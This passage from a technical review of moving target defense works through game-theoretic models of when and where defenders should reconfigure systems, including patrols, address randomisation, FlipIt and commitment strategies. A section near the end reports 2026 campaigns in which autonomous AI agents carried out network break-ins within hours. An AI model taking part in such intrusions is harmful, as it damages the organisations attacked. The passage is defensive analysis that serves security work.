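When $c \le 1$, the defender chooses uniformly among the $K + 1$ possibilities. The attacker succeeds with probability $1/(K+1)$ and the defender switches with probability $K/(K+1)$, so the expected cost per turn is $(1 + Kc)/(1+K)$. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ gives the total discounted cost. When $c > 1$, switching costs more than a successful attack, so the defender should never move.

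Under this rule, the switching rate drops abruptly to zero as $c$ passes the threshold. With three alternatives, the defender should switch in three turns out of four when $c$ is 0.99 and never when it is 1.01. Choosing the wrong plan near the threshold makes little difference, because the defender loses about 1 per turn under either plan.

Each additional alternative reduces the cost per turn by less than the one before. If $c = 0.5$, the cost is 0.75 with one alternative, 0.625 with three and 0.5625 with seven. It never falls below 0.5, the cost of a switch. The formula doesn't include the total number of configurations, so four configurations that all allow direct switches to one another are better than eight that each allow switches to only two others.

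If the defender can switch between any two configurations, the best plan for $c < 1$ is to draw uniformly from all of them, which is a memoryless strategy. Under these assumptions, Markov strategies have an advantage only when some switches are impossible or switching costs are uneven.

Feng and colleagues then ran simulations with less regular systems. In one with ten configurations, the best plan sometimes switched from configuration 5 to configuration 2 at a cost of 0.39, but never to configuration 7, even though that switch cost only 0.30. Switching away from configuration 7 was costly, so its expected future cost was much higher. A configuration with more alternatives could also have a higher total cost than one with fewer.

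In 100 random systems of 50 configurations, the best plan did significantly better than choosing uniformly or favoring low-cost switches, especially when switching costs were high. It was bound to do at least as well, since the simulated attackers behaved exactly as the theory assumes. More surprisingly, favoring low-cost switches sometimes did worse than choosing uniformly. When each configuration could switch to an average of eight others, systems with 40, 200 and 1,000 configurations had almost the same cost. Feng and colleagues therefore advise defenders to add possible switches before adding configurations.

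### Testing the assumptions

The theorem treats all configurations as equally valuable and equally hard to attack. Without this assumption, a uniform choice can be poor. In the hiding game, for example, a uniform draw does no better than staying in the safest place, even when moves are free. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* allows losses to depend on the configuration, the attack and the type of attacker, and one attack can work against several configurations. Attack times can also vary, so the defender chooses when and where to move, as in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (2019). This model is more realistic, but the simple rule of choosing uniformly among the lowest-cost options no longer applies.

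*Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* keeps the assumption that the attacker always learns the previous configuration. Both models treat this as the worst case for the defender, which is sensible if the attacker has time to probe the system. But if attackers often know less, this assumption can make the defender move too much.

Suppose there are four equally valuable configurations, a new attacker arrives each turn, and a fraction $q$ of attackers know the previous configuration. The defender switches with probability $y$, choosing evenly among the other three. For $y$ up to 3/4, the cost per turn is

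$$q(1-y) + \frac{1-q}{4} + cy.$$

Increasing $y$ reduces the loss to informed attackers at rate $q$ and raises the switching cost at rate $c$, so frequent switching is worthwhile only if $c < q$. When all attackers are informed, this becomes the rule from Feng and colleagues. If only half are informed and $c = 0.6$, the defender's total loss per turn is 0.70 under their plan but only a little over 0.625 with very rare switching.

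Kassem, Rifà Pous and Garcia-Alfaro, in *MT2M*, assume instead that the attacker knows how likely each critical service is to be at each place in the network, but not where the defender has currently moved it. They report defense costs up to 15% lower than with traditional methods, for comparable security. However, they calculate the expected damage from the location probabilities alone. In the two-target game, the same calculation would give a loss of 0.75 for the guard who seldom moves, but that guard would lose 1.25 to an attacker who saw the last stage. Before relying on such savings, a defender would need good reason to believe that attackers can't find out where a service has just been.

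### Patrols with travel limits

Distance limits where a patrol can go next. Tsodikovich and colleagues describe an environmental inspector who travels between possible illegal dump sites. Fuel costs money, and nobody watches the sites while the inspector is on the road. Researchers usually represent the locations as points on a graph, with lines joining those that a patrol can travel between in one stage.

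Suppose a ranger protects three equally valuable areas in a row, A, B and C, and can stay put or move to a neighboring area at each stage. If the ranger could move to any area, they could choose among the three uniformly at random, and a poacher would succeed two thirds of the time. But the ranger can't get from A to C in one stage, so a poacher who saw the ranger at A can attack C in the next stage with no risk of meeting them.

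The ranger can't prevent this, so the best plan is to spend less time at the ends. From A or C, the ranger should always return to B, and from B, choose each of the three areas with probability 1/3. The ranger is then at B for three fifths of the stages. The poacher succeeds two thirds of the time after seeing the ranger at B and every time after seeing the ranger at an end, so the average is

$$\tfrac{3}{5} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{5} \cdot 1 = 0.8.$$

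The travel limits raise the poacher's success rate from 67% to 80%. Staying at B permanently would raise it to 100%.

Xu and colleagues explain that in most adversarial patrolling games, the attacker can see every movement of a single patroller but needs time to carry out the attack, which gives the patroller a chance to return. In their own model, the attack is instantaneous, but there can be several patrollers and the attacker can watch only a few places.

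### What one sighting gives away later

Even a poacher who can't watch continuously learns something from a single sighting, because each position limits the next. If the ranger follows the best plan for the three areas, a poacher who sees the ranger at A can calculate the chance of meeting the ranger at C afterwards:

| Stages after the sighting at A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
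| Chance that the ranger is at C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The information is most valuable immediately, when C is certain to be empty, and then gradually loses value. It would never lose value if the patrol followed a fixed order.

With several patrollers, a sighting also reveals something about where the others can be. Xu and colleagues model this with a grid that has one column per period and, in each column, one point per area. A patrol route is a path through the grid that respects the travel limits, and an allocation is the set of points that the routes together cover. They address the leak by maximising entropy, as for leaks within a single stage.

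Travel limits make this most random mixture harder to find. Xu and colleagues proved that the problem is intractable in general, even with two periods. They found efficient methods for two practical cases, one with a small fixed number of patrollers and one with air marshals who fly out and back. For other cases, they offered an approximate method called CARD, which builds a different random mixture each time it runs.

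The tests of these methods used random zero-sum games. The patrol tests had two patrollers and nine areas, and the attacker watched some areas in the first period and struck in the last. As the number of periods grew, the attacker's payoff against the most random strategy approached the level with no leak. With nine periods, it stayed close to that level even when the attacker watched six of the nine areas. The standard method, which mixes only a few allocations, did worse as the attacker watched more areas. In air marshal games with 100 flights to protect, the standard method used an average of 53 allocations, while 100,000 draws from the most random strategy produced 99,997 different allocations.

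The patrol results are encouraging for defenders whose attackers need time to prepare, but much of the success comes from the long gap between watching and striking. If a poacher sees the ranger at A and attacks C at the next stage, randomizing over complete routes doesn't help, because no permitted route gets from A to C in time. Preventing that attack would take another ranger or a faster way to travel.

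## How often to move

In the models so far, the defender could move once per fixed-length stage. On a real system, the defender has to choose that length. Shorter stages give an attacker less time to use what they have learned, but the defender incurs the switching cost more often. How much the defender gains from shorter stages depends on how the attack works.

### Guessing a secret

Suppose an attacker has to find a secret, such as a memory address, among $N$ equally likely possibilities, and learns after each try only whether the guess was right. If the secret stays the same, the attacker can cross off every wrong guess, and the search takes $(N+1)/2$ tries on average. If the defender redraws the secret after every try, each try succeeds with probability $1/N$ regardless of earlier guesses, and the search takes $N$ tries on average.

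Constant movement at most doubles the average number of tries an attacker needs to find the secret. With $N = 65{,}536$ possible values, the average rises from about 32,769 tries to 65,536. Movement makes almost no difference against an attacker who gives up early, because 1,000 tries find a fixed secret 1.53% of the time and a moving one 1.51% of the time. A patient attacker is no longer certain to succeed, since 65,536 tries always find a fixed secret but find a moving one only 63% of the time.

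PaX, an early system for randomising memory addresses on Linux, gave shared code libraries about 65,536 possible positions. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, describes an attack by Shacham and colleagues on a web server protected by PaX, which took 216 seconds on average. That is about 150 tries per second. At that speed, redrawing the address after every try would have delayed the attacker for about seven minutes instead of three and a half. The defender could get the same delay by randomising once among twice as many positions.

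Evans and colleagues conclude that re-randomising adds little to one-time randomisation against guessing. It only doubles the duration of the attack, which is still fast if there are few possibilities and was already slow enough if there are many. Attackers can also make the secret easier to guess, for example by putting 127 instructions that do nothing in front of the malicious code, so that a jump to any of them works. This can cut 65,536 possibilities to 512, and re-randomising still only doubles the search.

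Re-randomising doesn't help against some attacks. An attacker who sends a malicious database command through a web form doesn't need any memory addresses, so it doesn't matter how often they change. Other attackers trick the program into applying the randomised secret to their own data, which works whatever the secret is.

### Leaks and attacks in several steps

Movement is more useful when an attacker can learn the secret without guessing all of it at once. For example, an attacker can make some programs send back part of their memory that contains an address. If the address never changes, a single leak permanently defeats the defense, but choosing a new address makes the leaked one useless. The defender has to move quickly, because Evans and colleagues point out that attackers can automate the attack, so the time between the leak and the attack may be only two network round trips.

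Moving helps most when the attacker has to learn several things in turn. Evans and colleagues analyse a four-byte key that an attacker can find one byte at a time. This takes four searches of 256 values each, or 514 probes on average and at most 1,024, whereas guessing all four bytes together would mean searching about 4.3 billion keys.

Now suppose the defender redraws the key after every $m$ probes, so that the attacker has to start again. The right value of each byte is equally likely to come at any point in its search, and the attacker succeeds only if the four searches take no more than $m$ probes in total. For the values of $m$ considered here, the chance of this is

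$$P(m) = \binom{m}{4} \Big/ 256^4.$$

The average number of probes is then roughly $m/P(m)$. The last column of the table assumes 150 probes per second, as in the attack on the web server.

| Key redrawn after | Average probes needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 514 | 3 seconds |
| 100 probes | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| 50 probes | 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 25 probes | 8.5 million | 16 hours |
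| 4 probes | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Evans and colleagues call movement ineffective when the key is redrawn every 50 or 100 probes, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. Movement at this rate makes the attack take over 200 times as many probes, but it still takes only twelve minutes. They thought redrawing after every few messages would be too demanding for most servers. They also cite an experiment that redrew similar keys every 100 milliseconds and slowed programs by 14% on average. At that rate, an attacker would have time for about 15 probes per key, and the attack would take three and a half days on average.

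The defender can also redraw the key after an event instead of after a fixed time. Wrong guesses often crash the program, so a crash is a natural trigger. But a skilled attacker may find a probe that doesn't cause a crash, so Evans and colleagues favor combining triggers with a regular schedule.

### Security capacity

*Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games* (Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2016) offers a general way to measure moving target defenses. In its simplest model, a server hides at one of $N$ network addresses. At each time step, the defender moves the server with probability $\lambda$, the attacker probes an address with probability $\mu$, and otherwise nothing happens. The model is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state represents how far the attacker has searched since the last move, and in the final state the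 attacker has found the server.

In the long run, the attacker spends a fraction $w \approx \mu/(\lambda N)$ of the time in this winning state. Maleki and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching it within the first $T$ steps is at most $Tw$. They define the security capacity as $c = -\log_2 w$, so an attacker with $2^t$ steps succeeds with probability at most $2^{-(c-t)}$. With 65,536 addresses and $\lambda = \mu = 1/2$, the capacity is 16. An attacker with 1,024 ($2^{10}$) steps therefore succeeds with probability at most $2^{-6}$, or 1.6%, and the actual chance is about 0.8%.

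Moving more often hardly delays the discovery of a single target, but it shortens the time for which the attacker can use it. Suppose the attacker probes in 90% of steps. Whether the defender moves in 10% of steps or 1%, the chance of finding the server within 1,000 steps is about 1.4%. The attacker then stays in the winning state for 10 steps on average in the first case and 100 in the second. Because $w$ counts all of these steps, the capacity is 12.8 in the first case and only 9.5 in the second. The capacity keeps rising as the defender moves more often, which is why the formula seems to contradict Evans and colleagues.

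Movement delays the attacker far more when there are several targets. Suppose the defender hides four servers among the 65,536 addresses, each defensive move relocates one of them, and the attacker has to know all four locations at once. If the attacker and defender move at equal rates, the capacity is at least 56, so the attacker has at most a one in 67 million chance of succeeding within a billion steps. If the servers never moved, 65,536 probes would find them all.

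Defenses can also be layered, so that an attacker can work on the second only while in the winning state of the first. If two layers each have a capacity of 16 and the defender moves in half the steps, their combined capacity is at least 31. This holds only if the attacker can't reach the second layer by another route. Evans and colleagues warn that if an attacker can probe two defenses separately, the total effort is the sum of the effort for each search, not the product.

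*Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) extends the idea to a defender who gets better at blocking attacks after seeing more attempts. If the blocking rate levels off below 100%, a persistent attacker can still complete a long attack in a realistic time. If it approaches 100% fast enough, the chance of completing the attack becomes negligible as the number of steps grows.

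### FlipIt and the timing of moves

In the games so far, the attacker has wanted to find something once. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies a contest for lasting control of a resource such as a password. Either player can move at any time and take control immediately. The defender moves by resetting the password and the attacker by stealing it. Each move has a cost, and neither player sees the other's moves. A player finds out who was in control only by moving, so players sometimes waste a move when they already have control. Each player's benefit is the fraction of time in control minus the average cost of moving per unit of time.

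Regular intervals are efficient if neither player learns when the other moves. Suppose the defender resets the password every 10 days. An attacker who steals it at a random moment keeps it for 5 days on average. If the resets come at random with the same average interval, the attacker keeps it for 10 days on average, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that a regular schedule with a random starting point beats every strategy that moves at the same average rate but draws its intervals independently from a fixed distribution. The proof assumes that the opponent also uses one of these two kinds of strategy.

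The result no longer holds if the attacker learns when the defender last moved. This is realistic for passwords, since a thief can keep trying the stolen one and notice when it stops working. If the defender resets the password every 10 days, an attacker who notices one reset can predict all the later ones. The attacker then steals the new password immediately after each reset and controls the account almost all the time.

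The defender can prevent this by using memoryless timing, in which a reset is equally likely at every moment, so knowing the date of the last reset doesn't help to predict the next one. The intervals between resets then follow an exponential distribution. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that the attacker's best response is to strike at regular intervals. The table shows how much of the time the attacker controls the account if a theft costs the attacker as much as 4 days of control is worth. In every case the attacker knows the average interval between resets, and uses the best regular schedule except against predictable resets.

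| Defender's resets | Attacker never learns when resets happen | Attacker learns the last reset |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days exactly | 55% | Almost 100% |
| At random, every 10 days on average | 54% | 54% |

Regular resets have no advantage over random ones, even in the first column, because the attacker strikes every 9 days against regular resets and every 14 days against random ones. Regular resets would do better against any fixed schedule of thefts.

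A defender who moves often enough can make the attacker give up. Suppose each theft costs the attacker as much as 4 days of control is worth. If the attacker doesn't know when resets happen, resetting every 8 days or less is enough. If the attacker learns when the last reset happened, regular resets must be less than 4 days apart, and random ones must average 4 days apart or less. If a reset costs the defender as much as one day of control is worth, resetting every 4 days uses up a quarter of the account's value. Making resets cheaper lets the defender spend less on each one and afford enough of them to drive the attacker away.

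Purely random timing isn't the best choice because it sometimes produces two moves in quick succession. Van Dijk and colleagues simulated a defender who waits for a fixed time after each move before starting the random interval. When an attack cost twice as much as a defensive move, this wait raised the defender's benefit from 0.50 to 0.72 and the average interval between moves from 10 to about 18 units of time. Across the costs they tested, the defender's benefit rose by 15% to 140%. Nobody had proved which distribution of intervals was best.

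### Attack time and the length of the interval

In FlipIt, an attack takes effect at once, but in practice an attacker needs time to study a configuration and break into it. If this takes $\xi$ hours and the defender moves every $\tau$ hours, the attacker controls the system for $\max(\tau - \xi, 0)$ hours of each interval.

Suppose an attack takes 10 hours, the defender moves every 12 hours, and the attacker always picks the right attack. The attacker then controls the system for the last 2 hours of each interval, or a sixth of the time. If the attack time halves to 5 hours and the defender still moves every 12, this share rises to $7/12$, or 58%. To bring it back to a sixth, the defender has to move every 6 hours, twice as often as before.

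The problem is harder when attack times vary. If they follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 hours, moving every 12 hours leaves the attacker in control 42% of the time, because many attacks succeed early. To reduce that to a sixth of the time, the defender would have to move about every 3.8 hours. If the average attack time halves, the interval still has to halve to keep the attacker's share of control the same.

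A sixth is an arbitrary goal, and a defender who weighs costs would choose a different interval. Suppose an hour of attacker control costs 1, each move costs 4, and the attack is known to take 10 hours. Moving every 12 hours costs $(2 + 4)/12 = 0.5$ per hour, while moving every 10 hours costs only 0.4, because the attacker never gets in. If the attack time falls to 5 hours, the best plan is to move every 5 hours, at a cost of 0.8 per hour. Faster attacks justify more frequent moves only until the attack time falls below 4 hours. Keeping the attacker out then costs more than letting them stay, so the defender needs cheaper moves or another defense.

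### Choosing where and when together

*Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* combines the choice of interval with the choice of the next configuration. When the system is in configuration $i$, the defender chooses the probability $p_{ij}$ of moving to each configuration $j$ and the length $\tau_i$ of the next interval. The attacker knows the strategy and the previous configuration, and chooses one attack for the whole interval. If attack $a$ takes time $\xi_{a,j}$ against configuration $j$ and then earns $R_{a,j}$ per unit of time, the attacker picks the attack with the highest value of

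$$\sum_j p_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau_i - \xi_{a,j})^+\big]\,R_{a,j}.$$

The interval between moves can change which attack is best. Suppose the defender chooses between two configurations with equal probability. An attack on the first takes 10 hours and then earns 3 per hour, while an attack on the second takes 4 hours and then earns 1 per hour. With a 12-hour interval, the first attack is worth $0.5 \times 2 \times 3 = 3$ and the second $0.5 \times 8 \times 1 = 4$, so the attacker prefers the second. With a 20-hour interval, they are worth 15 and 8, so the attacker prefers the first.

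The defender minimises the losses from attacks plus the switching costs, divided by the total time. This is a semi-Markov decision process, which differs from the Markov decision process of Feng and colleagues in that steps can last for different lengths of time. The solution method has four parts:

1. It converts the problem to one with equal steps, by dividing each interval's cost by its length and making the system leave configurations with long intervals proportionally less often.
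2. It starts with a guess at the future cost of being in each configuration.
3. For each configuration, it tries every interval on a grid. For each interval, it finds the best probabilities, taking into account how every type of attacker would respond.
4. It updates the future costs and repeats the third part until they all change by nearly the same amount.

A faster version, called relative value iteration, subtracts the future cost of one reference configuration from all the others after each round. The paper proves that the basic method gets as close as desired to the best strategy for the intervals on the grid. An earlier model, *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, required every possible switch to have a small positive probability. Dropping this requirement lets the defender permanently abandon a poor configuration.

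The experiments used the four-configuration web application from Sengupta and colleagues, with the same three types of attacker. Payoffs and attack times came from the US National Vulnerability Database for January 2013 to August 2016. The database scores how easy each flaw is to exploit from 0 to 10, and the average attack time was one divided by this score, so a flaw with a score of 8 took 0.125 units of time on average. Switching costs ranged from 4 to 12. Staying in the same configuration cost 2, because the defender still cleaned the system and removed any attacker at the end of each interval.

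The defender could choose intervals from 0.1 to 2.6 in steps of 0.1. As the weight on switching costs rose from 0 to 0.3, the best intervals grew longer, and above 0.3 every strategy used the maximum of 2.6. With weights between 0.2 and 0.9, the new strategy mostly switched between the two PostgreSQL configurations. From 0.9 upwards, it stayed on Python with PostgreSQL. Its cost was lower throughout than that of a uniform draw or the memoryless strategy from Sengupta and colleagues. Choosing the interval helped the other two strategies more than the new one, which had already reduced its costs by staying in the same configuration.

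The comparison probably makes the new strategy look better than it is, because the program for the memoryless strategy approximated switching costs badly, a problem noted in the paper. The result for long intervals is also hard to interpret, because 2.6 was the longest interval allowed and the best one may have been longer. At that length, an attacker who correctly chose a flaw with a score of 8 would control the system for about 95% of the interval, so the defender had nearly given up on keeping attackers out. The model also makes long intervals look safer than they are, because an attacker who chooses the wrong attack has to wait for the next move before trying another.

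### How fast AI-assisted attacks proceed

Evidence from 2026 suggests that attack times are falling sharply. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, report that an attacker used autonomous AI agents to breach a company's network within hours. Palo Alto Networks says the attack took under 10 hours, compared with around two weeks for several human attackers doing the same work (Chee, 2026, *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*).

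Taken at face value, this would greatly change the interval between moves. To limit the attacker's control of the system to a sixth of the time, a defender has to move every 17 days against a two-week attack and every 12 hours against a 10-hour attack, which is more than 30 times as often.

The ratio is uncertain, though, because only one of the two figures was observed. Cornelißen (2026, *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*) notes that the two weeks are Unit 42's estimate. The attacker also used only known flaws, so patching might have stopped the attack. Moving between configurations that share an unpatched flaw would not have stopped it, however often the defender moved.

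Later cases show that "attack time" can mean either the time an attacker is active or the time from start to finish. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers used AI agents to automate intrusions. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 10 of these campaigns between July and September. In one, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days. Another lasted 12 days. A defender who moved once a day would have interrupted both, but the first attacker could probably have finished within a day given a reason to hurry. Planning for the 140 minutes is safer, and keeping the share at a sixth then means moving every 168 minutes.

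Some attack steps are even faster. According to a Microsoft report from October, which Chee cites, AI has cut the time hackers need to steal data, find log-in details and spread through a network from days to minutes. If an attack took 30 minutes, the defender would have to move every 36 minutes, or 40 times a day. This is feasible for a memory key that a program can redraw, but hardly for a database that staff have to restructure and copy each time.

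AI agents are less reliable in the later steps of an attack. Chee describes a study in which the security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading models. All ten broke into the test system, but at least half struggled to steal log-in details and move between machines consistently. Moving target defense works best against attacks with many steps, so it could still help against these later steps if each move undoes the attacker's earlier progress. Changing a server's address does not undo that progress if the attacker has already stolen a password that works at the new address.

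Defenders can also try to lengthen the attack time with decoys, such as fake log-in details. In tests by the security company Horizon3, also described by Chee, 21 AI models fell for such decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. A decoy also sets off an alert, which lets the defender move at once instead of waiting for the interval to end.

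## Making protection depend on what the attacker did

In a zero-sum game that repeats unchanged, a defender gains nothing by reacting to earlier attacks. In other games, some patterns of play are much better for the defender than the best single-stage commitment and no worse for the attacker. The defender can sometimes use threats and rewards to get the attacker to follow such a pattern.

### A threat worked out

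Suppose one guard protects target A or target B. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target A | 5, −1 | −10, 4 |
| Target B | 0, 0 | −1, 3 |

If the guard is at A with probability $p$, an attack on A is worth $4 - 5p$ to the attacker and an attack on B is worth $3p$. When $p = 1/2$, both are worth 1.5. The attacker breaks the tie by attacking B, so the defender averages −0.5. Guarding A more often would leave B more exposed, and guarding it less often would send the attacker to A, where the defender would lose at least 2.5. The best one-stage commitment is therefore worth −0.5 to the defender.

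Now suppose the defender commits to a rule for the whole series of stages. The guard stays at A as long as the attacker follows a cycle of eight stages, striking A in three of them and B in five. If the attacker ever departs from the cycle, the defender switches permanently to the even draw. While the cycle lasts, the attacker and the defender average

$$\frac{3(-1) + 5(3)}{8} = 1.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3(5) + 5(-1)}{8} = 1.25.$$

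The attacker gets 1.5 either way, so following the cycle is a best response, and the defender gets 1.25 instead of −0.5. To make the attacker strictly prefer the cycle, the defender can ask for slightly fewer attacks on A. With attacks on A in 37 of every 100 stages, the attacker averages 1.52 and the defender 1.22.

The attacker knows that every attack on A will fail, but makes these attacks so that it can hit B without resistance the rest of the time.

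### Who would accept such a deal?

The whole benefit comes from the 5 that the defender gains by stopping an attack on A. If the defender gained $r$ instead, the cycle would give an average of $(3r - 5)/8$, which is better than −0.5 only when $r$ is above 1/3. The threat therefore doesn't help a defender who only avoids a loss by stopping an attack.

The attacker also has to be patient. Take a more generous cycle of four stages, with one attack on A and three on B, which gives the attacker 2 on average and the defender 0.5. When the turn to strike A comes, the attacker can strike B instead and get 3 rather than −1, followed by 1.5 per stage under the even draw. If the attacker discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per stage, keeping to the cycle is worthwhile only when

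$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4 \ge \tfrac{8}{3},$$

or $\gamma$ is at least about 0.84. An attacker who sees a one in five chance that each stage will be the last would break the deal.

The attacker must also be the same at every stage. If a new one arrives each time, each will strike B while the guard sits at A, and the defender will lose 1 per stage. An attacker arrested at A can't come back to collect the reward at B. The deal is more plausible for automated probes of a network, where a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and the defender may learn something from it. Even there, the defender would need to know that the probes came from one source.

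Carrying out the threat hurts the defender, who then gets −0.5 per stage at best and −2.5 if the attacker chooses A, so permanent punishment for a single mistake would not be worthwhile. With the four-stage cycle, the defender can deter a patient attacker with less harm to itself by using the even draw for three stages after a departure and then resuming the cycle where it stopped. An attacker who skips an attack on A then gets $3 + 3(1.5) = 7.5$ over four stages, less than the 8 from four ordinary stages.

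A known final stage is another difficulty, because the defender can't punish what the attacker does in it. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2022), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, solve this by putting the follower's worst stages first and the rewards at the end. In the game above, the attacks on A would come first. The attacker is most tempted to break the deal at the start, but won't if there are at most $3(T-1)/8$ attacks on A, where $T$ is the number of stages.

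| Stages | Attacks on A, all at the start | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 81 | 30 | 1.22 |
| 801 | 300 | 1.247 |

The shortfall from 1.25 is $2.25/T$. Collina and colleagues prove that the shortfall can shrink in proportion to $1/T$ in every two-player game, although the constant may grow exponentially with the number of actions.

### Why the current state may not be enough

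A defender using a Markov strategy can't threaten the attacker, because the strategy doesn't depend on what the attacker did. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) originally included a theorem that implied such threats were unnecessary. According to the theorem, the leader in a stochastic game, where the players move between states with different payoffs, could always find an optimal strategy that depended only on the current state. The corrected version of the paper labels the theorem false and gives a counterexample from Vincent Conitzer.

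In the counterexample, the follower moves first and can gain a tiny amount by inflicting a huge loss $M$ on the leader. Whatever the follower does, the game then moves to a second state, where the leader can inflict a loss of $M$ on the follower without losing anything. If the leader's action depends only on the state, it is the same whether or not the follower attacked, so the follower takes the tiny gain. If the leader instead commits to retaliating only after an attack, the follower is deterred and the leader loses nothing. Since $M$ can be any size, there is no limit to how much a leader can lose by ignoring what the follower did.

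The result depends on what the state includes. If the state included the follower's last action, the retaliating strategy would depend only on the state. Memory-one strategies work this way. One stage of memory is enough for Conitzer's example but not for the eight-stage cycle, because after an attack on B with the guard at A, a defender who remembers only that stage can't tell whether it was B's turn.

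Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, point out that commitment makes permanent punishments credible, since a leader who has committed can't back out when punishing becomes expensive. They also show that the leader may gain by announcing a random draw. In one of their games, the follower can stop and take 1, leaving the leader nothing, or continue to a second stage with these payoffs for the leader and the follower (taking their small constant to be 0.1):

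| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 2, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

If the leader tosses a fair coin between U and D and announces the result before the follower chooses, the follower expects 1.05 from continuing, and the leader averages 1. Without the announcement, the follower plays L only if U is almost certain. Continuing is then worth at most 0.1, so the follower stops. The leader gets nothing at any probability of U. Moving defenses usually depend on keeping the result secret, but in this game secrecy removes the follower's reason to continue.

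These examples were built to make reactions and announcements matter as much as possible. In *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues studied more typical cases by generating games at random. Most of the leader's advantage came from choosing among the equilibria that would exist without commitment. The additional benefit of commitment was small and fell as the number of actions grew.

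### Computing the best threat

For a repeated game in which nothing changes between stages, finding the best pattern of play is surprisingly easy. Let $q(d,a)$ be the share of stages in which the guard is at $d$ and the attack is at $a$, and let $v$ be the lowest average to which the defender can hold the attacker. The defender solves

$$\max_q \sum_{d,a} q(d,a)\,u_d(d,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{d,a} q(d,a)\,u_a(d,a) \ge v,$$

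where the shares are nonnegative and add up to 1, and $u_d$ and $u_a$ are the payoffs from one stage. Any pattern that gives the attacker at least $v$ can be supported by a threat to hold the attacker to $v$, and no attacker would accept less. In the example $v$ is 1.5, and the solution puts 3/8 on attacks on A and 5/8 on attacks on B, with the guard always at A. This confirms that 1.25 is the most any commitment can achieve.

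*Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games* (Zuo and Tang, 2015) introduced a linear program of this kind for infinitely repeated games. A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints, so computers can solve large ones quickly. With ten targets, this one has only 100 unknowns. Both players can use "machines", which are rules that can keep track of any amount of history. Collina and colleagues describe Zuo and Tang's method as running in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game.

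Finding the leader's best commitment is harder in stochastic games. Letchford and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard whether the leader remembers nothing, a fixed number of stages or everything, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. They found one exception, a leader with unlimited memory who can also send signals, and gave an approximate algorithm for that case.

### Zero-determinant strategies

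Cheng and colleagues propose a different way to use the attacker's last action. A zero-determinant strategy is a memory-one strategy that forces the players' long-run averages, $\bar u_d$ and $\bar u_a$, to satisfy

$$\alpha \bar u_d + \beta \bar u_a + \gamma = 0$$

whatever the attacker does. The defender chooses $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, within limits. Two physicists, Press and Dyson, discovered these strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as Ueda (2022), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, recounts. The name comes from their proof, in which a determinant equals zero.

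A simpler argument starts from the fact that, in the long run, the guard must arrive at target A as often as it leaves. The probability that the guard will be at A next, minus 1 if it is there now, therefore averages zero over time. The defender can choose the probabilities so that this difference is always proportional to $\alpha u_d + \beta u_a + \gamma$, which means that expression must also average zero.

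In the game above, for instance, the defender can force the two averages to add up to 1:

| Last stage | $u_d + u_a - 1$ | Chance that the guard moves |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A, attack on A | 3 | 0.3 |
| Guard at A, attack on B | 1 | 0.1 |
| Guard at B, attack on A | −7 | 0.7 |
| Guard at B, attack on B | −1 | 0.1 |

An attacker who always strikes A gets 0.5 on average, and so does the defender. One who always strikes B gets 1.5 and leaves the defender with −0.5. The two payoffs sum to 1 in both cases, but the attacker can choose how to divide that total. The best response is to strike A immediately after attacking B while it was guarded, and to strike B otherwise. This gives the attacker 2.72 and the defender −1.72.

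The attacker needs to remember only one stage to do this. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) cites a general result that the best response to a strategy with limited memory doesn't need a longer memory than that strategy has.

### Three types, and when they exist

The outcome would be better for the defender if the enforced line sloped upwards, because an attacker trying to earn more would then help the defender too. Cheng and colleagues describe three types of zero-determinant strategy:

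- An equalizer has $\alpha = 0$ and fixes the attacker's average, whatever the attacker does.
- An extortion strategy has $\beta = -\chi\alpha$ with $\chi \ge 1$. It enforces $\bar u_d - \theta = \chi(\bar u_a - \theta)$ for some baseline $\theta$, so with $\chi = 2$ every extra point for the attacker brings the defender two.
- A generous strategy has the same form with $\chi \le 1$, so the attacker gains at least as much as the defender from any improvement.

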